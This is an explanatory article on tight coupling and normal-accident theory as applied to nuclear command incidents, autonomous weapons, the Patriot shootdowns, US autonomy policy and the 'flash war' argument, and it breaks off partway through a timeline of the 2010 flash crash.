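# Tight coupling in military AI: autonomous weapons and the "flash war" argument

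## What is tight coupling, and what did it show about nuclear command?

A system is tightly coupled when one event quickly forces the next, with little time, spare capacity or choice in between. The American sociologist Charles Perrow used the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies produce disasters that nobody foresees. The political scientist Scott Sagan brought it into military affairs with a 1993 study of US nuclear weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre later extended it to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets that no person has individually chosen. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he called complex, tightly coupled systems "inherently vulnerable" to the kind of accident Perrow described. Similar reasoning underlies the fear of a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that starts or escalates because automated systems react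 to one another faster than people can intervene. The record of nuclear command is now partly declassified.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow worked out his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), sorted technologies along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a complex system, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, operators can face sequences of events that they cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The other dimension is coupling, and Perrow gave several marks of the tight kind:

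- The process depends on time. It will not wait while people work out what is happening.
- The steps have a fixed order, and usually only one method leads to the result.
- There is little slack, meaning the time, spare resources and freedom to improvise that let people absorb a failure before it spreads.
- Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers put them in beforehand.

A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week. A reactor allows no such postponement.

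At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Back-up pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. In Perrow's account, the main failures came within 13 seconds. Cooling water escaped through the stuck valve for 2 hours and 20 minutes before anyone found the fault. The failures followed one another so quickly because the system was tightly coupled, and the fault took so long to find because the system was complex. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

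Perrow distinguished system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated, from component failures, in which a part breaks and the damage follows a path engineers had anticipated. He called system accidents "normal" because, though rare, they are inevitable over time in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow also thought that no form of management could fully solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for debate and everyone must carry out the prescribed response at once. But if the system is also complex, the people nearest the trouble need discretion, because only they can investigate it and try things out. An organisation cannot easily train its staff to obey instantly and also expect them to depart from procedure. Perrow concluded that societies should give up systems of this kind where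 an accident would be catastrophic, including nuclear weapons.

### The case for high reliability

A group of researchers at Berkeley, with Todd La Porte as its pioneer, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) looks back on two decades of their work. The researchers found that aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids had very few serious accidents despite being hazardous. They credited leaders who gave safety and performance equal weight, extensive redundancy (back-up people and equipment), a strong shared culture, and constant learning from errors. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma was that long training can give people the same instincts, so an organisation can run by strict hierarchy on an ordinary day and let the person nearest the danger decide in an emergency.

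Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases count against Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. If this is right, the Berkeley studies are good evidence that slack works, but much weaker evidence about systems that cannot have it.

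### Bracken and the wiring of the arsenals

Paul Bracken, a former defence analyst, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the greatest change in nuclear forces over two decades was a "shift from loose to tight coupling", as quoted in a January 1985 review in The New York Review of Books. By coupling he meant the links between warning systems and the forces that would respond. Once satellites, radars, command posts and missile fields shared information almost instantly, an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other, which would then reinforce the first. Bracken thought something like this had happened in 1914, when railway timetables tied each power's mobilisation to its rivals'. The 1914 plans took two or three days to unfold, while the reviewer estimated that the nuclear equivalent could take as little as twenty minutes.

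The declassified record supports part of this. By the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), US radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later extended this to 25–30 minutes for missiles fired from the Soviet Union, but warning of a launch from a nearby submarine could be as short as three minutes. In 1972 the North American air defence command, NORAD, began linking its warning systems into a single network at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Better sensors therefore added time, but the network made it easier for an error at one site to reach the others.

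Both superpowers tightened the coupling further by adopting "launch on warning", the option of firing missiles before the enemy's had landed. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who said that planners had built a system that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

### Sagan's hard test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against each other in nuclear command. He chose it because it should have suited the optimists, so if Perrow's theory held there, it would probably hold in organizations without its advantages. No accidental nuclear war or detonation had happened. Political leaders gave prevention the highest priority, money for back-up systems was plentiful, and the people in charge of the weapons lived under military discipline, apart from civilian life. In the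 airborne alert of late 1962, US B-52 bombers flew some 20 million miles without a reported accident.

Sagan began as something of an optimist. According to lecture slides on the book from UNESP, a Brazilian university, he revised his beliefs that the chance of a serious nuclear accident was remote, that redundancy protected complex systems well enough, and that organisations learned by trial and error. If the high-reliability view were right, the archives should have shown few dangerous incidents, back-ups that caught them, and repairs that lasted. If Perrow were right, incidents should have kept happening, some of them caused by the back-ups, while the organisations explained them away. In *The Limits of Safety*, a short review of the book, Robertson notes that Sagan also used a later alert, in 1973, to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier trouble.

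### October 1962: a missile test and a false attack

When US forces went on alert at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight later that week. Crews began fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. They left the dummy warhead on this one and launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further word from Washington. Michael Krepon retells this story from Sagan's book in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The president's advisers, who were tracking the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba hour by hour, did not know about the launch.

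An observer in Moscow who knew that Vandenberg was arming its missiles might have mistaken the launch for the first shot of a war. But Krepon points out that nobody in Moscow could see it in time, because the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite. This left slack between the two countries that neither had planned, and Bracken later described that slack as shrinking.

Two days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida, then rechecked the data and confirmed the attack. A satellite had come over the horizon just as someone loaded the station's computers with a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In Sagan's account, the unit that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had been reassigned because of the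 crisis. None of these events was dangerous alone. NORAD recognised the mistake when the expected explosion did not occur.

Although commanders had only minutes here, the warning was small. A government can wait to see whether a single missile lands, but would find it much harder to wait if warned of hundreds.

### January 1968: the bomber over Thule

The Thule accident involved a safeguard more directly. The US Air Force had built one of its main warning radars at Thule, in north-west Greenland, and worried that a broken communications line might look like a Soviet strike on the site. It therefore kept a B-52 circling overhead so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if the radar went silent. The aircraft carried four hydrogen bombs because the flight was part of the airborne alert.

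On 21 January 1968, about six hours into the mission, a fire broke out on board the bomber and destroyed its electrical systems. The crew tried to reach the base, but the bomber struck the sea ice seven miles west of it at 3:39 p.m., as *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's...* (2026) recounts. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. The nuclear safety mechanisms worked, and there was no nuclear explosion.

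Sagan asked what NORAD would have seen if the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had caused a nuclear explosion. The link to Thule would have gone dead, detectors at the site would have signalled a nuclear blast, and the bomber that was there to rule out a false alarm would have been destroyed. Officers in Colorado would have had every sign of an attack and only minutes to interpret it. The bomb design did protect against a nuclear explosion that afternoon, but it was luck that the aircraft crashed seven miles away.

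The United States ended the airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. It had continued the flights at a reduced rate after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain, in 1966.

### November 1979: the training-tape alert

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, with 1,400 missiles displayed according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) observes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it did not look like a local fault. But all the command posts were displaying data from one computer, so their agreement was little evidence of a real attack.

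That computer had been running a test, and software simulating an attack passed from the test into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Early press reports mistakenly said that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. But within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit an attack. They had direct lines to the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of duty officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. These timings come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom passed up through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes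 as the time NORAD took to become confident that the warning was false.

Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, gives a more dramatic version in his memoirs. In it, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, is woken at three in the morning and comes within a minute of telephoning the president. That hour conflicts with PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, which puts the start of the alert shortly before 9 a.m. Gates may have mistakenly linked a call from another night to this alert. Brown's report is safer to rely on, though Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

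Five weeks earlier, a person had provided the slack instead of a data line. On 3 October, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Procedure called for the Pentagon duty officer to bring the defense secretary and Brzezinski into an emergency call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made a similar judgement in 1983. In Perrow's terms, both men loosened the coupling by not taking the next step in the sequence.

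### Why safeguards fail and lessons fade

Back-ups add parts, and every added part can interact with the others. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. The Thule bomber was a safeguard of this type, and so was an anti-sabotage alarm during the Cuban crisis. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing a fence and shot at it. The figure was a bear, but at an air base in Wisconsin the alarm came through as a signal that war had begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

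Redundancy can also make people bolder, because they trust the back-up, and it can hide faults. The psychologist James Reason argued that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who control it. If the next layer catches an error without anyone noticing, nobody has a reason to repair the layer that failed.

The events after the 1979 alert show that an organisation may learn little from a near miss. Before the alert, NORAD's staff had asked for a separate computer for tests, and their superiors had refused for lack of funds. In March 1980 the NORAD commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Three more false alerts followed within three months. The Pentagon traced the two in June to a failed 46-cent chip, which put 2s in place of zeros in routine messages that should have reported no missiles. SAC bomber crews started their engines. According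 to a Senate report, the 6 June alert occurred while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause of the 3 June alert. The Defense Department then got its separate test computer.

NORAD had learned something by June, since it launched no fighters that time. But Sagan thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid harder questions about the design of the whole system. He came to think Perrow was too hopeful in some respects. Military discipline can breed a loyalty that leads people to cover up errors, and commanders have careers and budgets to protect. Secrecy also kept useful knowledge from people who needed it. Blair cites a document, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, that lists at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The engineers responsible for weapon safety often lacked the information to make the weapons safer.

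### Near misses as evidence

Brown drew the opposite lesson from the November 1979 alert. He told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Sagan replied, in effect, that the alert had come on a quiet day, and that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

The cases support neither man entirely. In November 1979 the designed safeguard, a set of independent lines from the sensors, worked within a minute, which is a success for high-reliability theory. At Thule the bombs' safety devices worked, but nothing in the design kept the aircraft away from the radar. No US safeguard stopped the Vandenberg launch, and it stayed harmless because Soviet sensors were poor. A near miss counts in favor of the safeguards if something built for the purpose prevented disaster, and against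 them if chance did. By that measure Sagan's evidence is strongest for 1962 and weakest for 1979, though his point about learning holds in every case.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is only limited evidence that nuclear command is safe. If the risk had been a steady 1 percent a year since the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would still be about 46 percent. A clean record of that length is therefore consistent with both a very safe system and one that will probably fail within a century or so.

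Perrow's theory is hard to refute for the same reason. If no accident happens, a believer can say that not enough time has passed. Hopkins adds in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and defines its central terms too loosely to settle which systems it covers. The rival school has a similar weakness. One of its founders, Karlene Roberts, called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would pass. Sagan got round this by testing claims about process that archival evidence could contradict, such as whether back-ups cause failures and whether repairs last.

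Sagan, Perrow and La Porte argued over the result in 1994 in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte protested that his group had described how some organisations achieve safety and had never promised that others could do the same by copying them. That is a fair complaint about the label, but if high reliability only describes certain organisations, it gives no assurance about nuclear command.

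Dulac and colleagues reject the choice between the two schools. They argue that Perrow wrongly treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. But looser coupling has military disadvantages. According to Blair, Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers could seize a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to US submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force's land-based missile crews got no such pause, because they could lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

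## How does removing the human operator tighten coupling in a weapon?

Scharre argued in 2016 that a person who approves each attack adds slack to a weapon, much as a submarine crew adds slack to a chain of command by pausing before obeying an unexpected order. The weapon finds a target, then waits for approval. If one attack goes wrong, the operator can refuse the next one and keep the error from being repeated. Without the operator, the weapon attacks again without waiting, so a flaw in its targeting software can cause the same mistake repeatedly until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out.

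The argument is more about how large a failure could be than how likely it is. Scharre accepts that people make terrible mistakes in war and that a machine may make fewer under normal conditions. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the weapon usually does its job lawfully and well.

### Three kinds of human control

Scharre sorts weapons by what a person can do while they operate:

- Human in the loop (semi-autonomous): the weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack.
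- Human on the loop (supervised): the weapon keeps attacking unless a person who is watching stops it.
- Human out of the loop (fully autonomous): nobody can watch the weapon and stop it in time.

These labels do not indicate how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine is very simple, and nobody supervises it. The labels can also overstate how much control a person has. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control".

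### Damage potential

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it can do, if it fails, before a person can correct it. This depends on the hazard of each attack (the size of the warhead and the kind of target), the delay before correction, the rate of fire, the size of the magazine, and the weapon's range and endurance. A military must also count how many weapons in use share the flaw, because copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way.

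How long and how widely a weapon can search affects its risk, even when the sensor and warhead stay the same. The American HARM missile homes in on a radar that a person has chosen, and flies for about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radars that nobody has located in advance. If the same faulty sensor mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. But each Harpy can hit only one target, and a commander who learns of the error can stop launching more. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles, which Scharre treats as hypothetical, could go on to the next target.

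Suppose a weapon carries 16 missiles, and a fault makes it attack a wrong target every 5 seconds. A supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice and stop it. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Control | What ends the failure | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The operator refuses the second attack | 1 |
| On the loop | The supervisor stops the weapon after 60 seconds | 12 |
| Out of the loop | The weapon runs out of missiles | 16 |
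| Out of the loop, fifty weapons with the same flaw | All fifty run out of missiles | 800 |

If no one approves each attack, the number of wrong attacks by one weapon is the delay divided by the time between shots, or the number of missiles in the magazine if that is smaller. In this example, the supervisor saves only four missiles, and would save none with a delay of 80 seconds. A person on the loop therefore loosens the coupling only if they can act before the magazine is empty. The figure of one wrong attack for a person in the loop is a best case, since it assumes the operator realises that the first attack was a mistake.

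In this example, a defender of autonomous weapons would need to prove that a single unsupervised weapon with 16 missiles fails one-sixteenth as often as the operator-approved version, so that both make the same number of wrong attacks on average. Good software might achieve that. But the average is the same whether fifty failures are spread over a year or all happen on one afternoon. Scharre thinks people protect a force against such mass failures because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

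### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre regards both as normal accidents.

On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been a proper target. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the error, but it failed too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that many training exercises had already revealed this weakness. The last safeguard was the operator, who had to approve the launch and accepted the software's classification. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's crew.

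The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false. Electromagnetic interference had probably produced it, possibly because units had arranged their radars unusually. The operator brought the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so the change to "ready" was in effect an order to fire. The battery launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18C fighter and killed its pilot. The missile's seeker may have locked onto the jet because it was nearby, but investigators could not establish the reason.

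The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the campaign, so these two made up 18 percent, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. The rate was tiny relative to the number of opportunities for error. The coalition deployed 60 batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, which gives about 2.5 million possible pairings of a battery with a flight. No aircraft passed every battery, but a battery could observe the same aircraft more than once, and the Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions.

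Two shootdowns in 2.5 million encounters amount to roughly one error per million. A weapon that wrongly attacked one friendly aircraft in 10,000 might look safe in a test report, but it would make 250 such attacks over the same number of encounters. Tests can hardly show that an error rate is below one in a million. For 95 percent confidence, testers would need about three million independent trials without an error, under conditions that matched the war.

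### Did the operators act as a buffer?

The Patriot cases also provide an objection to Scharre's argument, because the weapons killed friendly pilots even though people had authority over them. The Army's investigation of the Tornado shootdown criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Army researchers called this automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it. Requiring approval from an operator who accepts whatever appears on the screen adds very little slack.

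The operator in the F/A-18 shootdown did not realise that the battery would fire, so automation bias does not explain the shootdown. Scharre counts both this shootdown and the earlier one as engagements with a human in the loop, but by his own account the battery that hit the F/A-18 needed no separate approval to fire once it was ready.

He replies that people still stopped the failures from multiplying, because crews saw that something was wrong, regained control and ceased firing. He thinks the rare conditions behind the F/A-18 accident would probably not have recurred, but those behind the Tornado accident could have. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept making the same mistake.

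The reply is plausible, though it depends on a scenario that never happened. Some of the useful slack came between engagements, when commanders ordered the batteries onto standby. Commanders would have the same opportunity whenever an unsupervised weapon returned from a short mission. The danger Scharre describes is greatest when a weapon carries many missiles and stays out of reach for a long time. The Tornado case also weakens his point about human variety, since crews who have all learned to trust the same display are likely to make the same mistakes.

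### C-RAM and the loss of communications

Scharre prefers to combine automation with human judgement, and his model is C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at US bases. Its radars detect and track the incoming rounds. Because friendly aircraft often fly nearby, the software marks a no-fire zone around each one. A human operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the attack, but does not aim the gun.

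Software and the human operator are overlapping safeguards because they have different strengths. Software can track every aircraft more reliably than a person can, but a person may recognise a situation the designers never considered. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too quickly.

But a human operator needs time to act as a circuit breaker, and mortar rounds arrive within seconds. Scharre describes a similar limit in chess. When he wrote, a person and a computer together played better than either alone in slow games, but with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. For the same reason, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a supervised mode that lets them fire without waiting for approval. These mostly protect crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where people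 can physically switch the weapon off if the software fails.

The operator of a distant drone has no such access, and an enemy can jam the radio link, so the designers must decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. A fail-safe drone attacks only targets a person has already approved and cannot use lethal force to defend itself. A fail-dangerous drone follows the same rule for offensive attacks but may shoot back in self-defence. A fail-deadly drone may also attack new targets it finds itself.

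If a weapon is fail-deadly, meaning it keeps attacking after losing its communications link, jamming would remove the human who approves or supervises its attacks, perhaps when the situation was most confused. A fail-safe drone, which stops attacking when it loses the link, avoids this but may be easy to destroy. Scharre thinks it might be justified to let a drone defend itself in limited ways without a link, but he is less convinced that unsupervised offensive weapons are needed. A jam-resistant link can carry a small amount of data over a short distance, so a person in a nearby vehicle could still approve targets.

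### Does the fault lie in how militaries buy software?

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years before the weapon entered service. The US military has usually bought software by the waterfall method, which fixes the requirements first and then has the contractor design, build and test the product in that order. Operators can comment only near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to confusing controls, leaves some hazards undiscovered, and makes others too costly to fix once they are found.

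In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since the cause was well understood and a fix existed.

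Ding's main cases include the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A third is the USS *John McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems in the ship's navigation software. The fourth case is a success, the US military's use of software from Kessel Run during the 2021 Kabul airlift. Kessel Run's developers worked in short cycles and kept revising the product, which Ding credits with reducing the risks.

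This account explains well why the Patriot crews were so badly placed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Better procurement could make a crew less likely to misread its own weapon, as the operator did on 2 April.

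It would not remove Scharre's concern, however. Ding explains how faults get into a weapon, while damage potential measures what happens once a fault appears. Ding also concedes that even closely involved operators cannot anticipate every situation in which a system will run. The interference that created the false missile track could be an example, since it may have arisen only when several radars operated together in the field. Human approval is not a general remedy either. At Dhahran the weapon failed to stop an attack, so an operator's power to refuse a launch would not have helped.

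### Can a careful organisation manage the risk?

Some of the best evidence for high-reliability theory comes from the US Navy. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on submarine design, materials, construction and testing that the Navy began after losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After SUBSAFE began, it had lost only one by the time an admiral testified to Congress in 2003. That was the USS *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

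Aegis, the Navy's computerised air-defence system for warships, is a closer comparison to an autonomous weapon because it can fire automatically. Its crews train intensively, set the rules for automatic fire in advance and can intervene from inside the ship. Their work suggests that a disciplined organisation can use a highly automated weapon with care. However, the crew of an Aegis ship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

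Scharre doubts that militaries could copy such standards for all autonomous weapons. The US submarine service is small and unusual, and other parts of the US military may not share its habits. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Autonomous weapons could spread to many countries, including some that care little about safety, and armed forces might not think that weapons with a reputation for precision need special treatment. An Aegis crew can also notice trouble and depart from the plan during an engagement, while the crew of an unsupervised weapon can do so only before launch or after the weapon returns.

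### Is delay the same thing as coupling?

Damage potential lets a military estimate tight coupling, but it leaves out some of Perrow's marks of it, such as the fixed order of steps. That order mattered in the F/A-18 shootdown. The operator may have had time to think before bringing the battery to "ready", but "ready" led straight to "fire", with no step in between at which anyone could object. A separate firing command might have helped, while a faster supervisor would not necessarily have done so.

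Complexity also lengthens the delay before correction. A supervisor has to notice a failure, work out its cause and choose the right response before acting, and an opaque system slows these steps, as it did at Three Mile Island. A long delay can therefore come from a slow radio link or from a confused crew, and the two problems need different remedies.

Fifty weapons with the same flaw fail together because they are copies, even if they are not connected and one failure does not cause the next. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Cutting the links between the weapons would not help, but using different software in different weapons might. Removing the operator tightens the coupling between one weapon's successive attacks, but the total of 800 in the example also depends on how many identical weapons a military sends out at once.

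### From Zaporizhzhia to Directive 3000.09

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", with the Harpy as a rare exception. On 24 August 2026 The New York Times reported that a Russian drone controlled by an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The 6 July attack, at a petrol station, killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

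The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's findings. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found small Nvidia computers worth a few hundred dollars, with stored terrain images for navigation and code for recognising certain kinds of target. An operator apparently chose the destination, such as a petrol station, and the drone picked its own aiming point there, such as a propane tank. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). That supports Scharre's worry that such weapons could spread easily.

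If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody could control the drone or call it back after takeoff. But the strike is weak evidence for the runaway failure that Scharre feared, because each drone could explode only once and a person had chosen the general target. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), this one hit a wall and exploded before reaching its aiming point, scattering shrapnel. That suggests a navigation error more than a mistaken choice of target. A flaw shared across drones would be more dangerous in larger waves, and Meduza describes one large attack on the city following another. Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea.

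The main US policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase without a clear definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it also requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". This requirement addresses the confusion behind the F/A-18 shootdown. According to a senator's summary in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow someone to terminate their use. The last two reduce damage potential by limiting a weapon's reach and the delay before correction.

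On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the existing rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

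On 10 June the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene in or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A drone without an antenna could hardly meet those conditions. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, the kind of evidence Sagan thought nuclear organisations had failed to learn from. But it also urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them.

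## Could automated forces on two sides escalate a conflict before people can stop it?

When two automated forces face each other, a shot by one can trigger a response from the other, so a small mistake can escalate. A faulty weapon acting alone can do only as much harm as its ammunition allows. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asked whether such an exchange could produce a "flash war", a term he took from the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell by almost a tenth within minutes and then recovered. Altmann and Sauer had already made a similar argument for banning autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

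### The argument in five premises

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which swarms of armed drones patrol close to each other. A sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. The software has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back, and its reaction looks like an attack to the software on the other side. The general argument rests on five premises:

1. Both sides delegate the use of force. Each must let its machines fire without approval, at least in self-defence. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not work against an enemy without autonomous weapons.
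2. Each system reacts to the other. A shot or sudden movement by one side has to trigger a response, and that response has to trigger another.
3. Neither side can test the combination beforehand. This is true if rivals keep their software secret and nobody can predict the interaction from one side's program alone.
4. Reactions outrun human correction. Serious harm must occur before people can notice the exchange, understand it and order their own side to stop.
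5. Nobody outside can halt the exchange. There must be no authority that can impose a pause on both sides, and neither side must be willing to pause alone.

If all five hold, a malfunction could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a larger one, without any leader choosing it.

Competition could lead militaries to let machines decide when to fire. Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to trust machines might force the United States to reconsider. Delegation alone does not create a loop of escalation, because a ship's defences can shoot down a missile automatically without giving the enemy a new attack to respond to. The risk of a loop arises when the software also fires at whoever launched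 the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced defensive systems already target the source of incoming fire.

An experiment that Scharre watched in California shows why testing is difficult. Researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School flew ten drones against ten in a mock dogfight with simulated shots. Each swarm's human commander only told it to start. The swarms used the same aircraft and algorithm, and were so evenly matched that they sometimes circled in a stalemate. A military can rehearse against a copy of its own software in this way, but a real enemy would use different software.

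### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already unsteady that day because of the European debt crisis. The main steps, in US Eastern Time, come from Scharre and from the regulators' findings as reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*:

- 2:32 p.m.: The fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
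- The next few minutes: High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade in millionths of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.
- 2:41 to 2:44: The futures fell about 3 percent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings.
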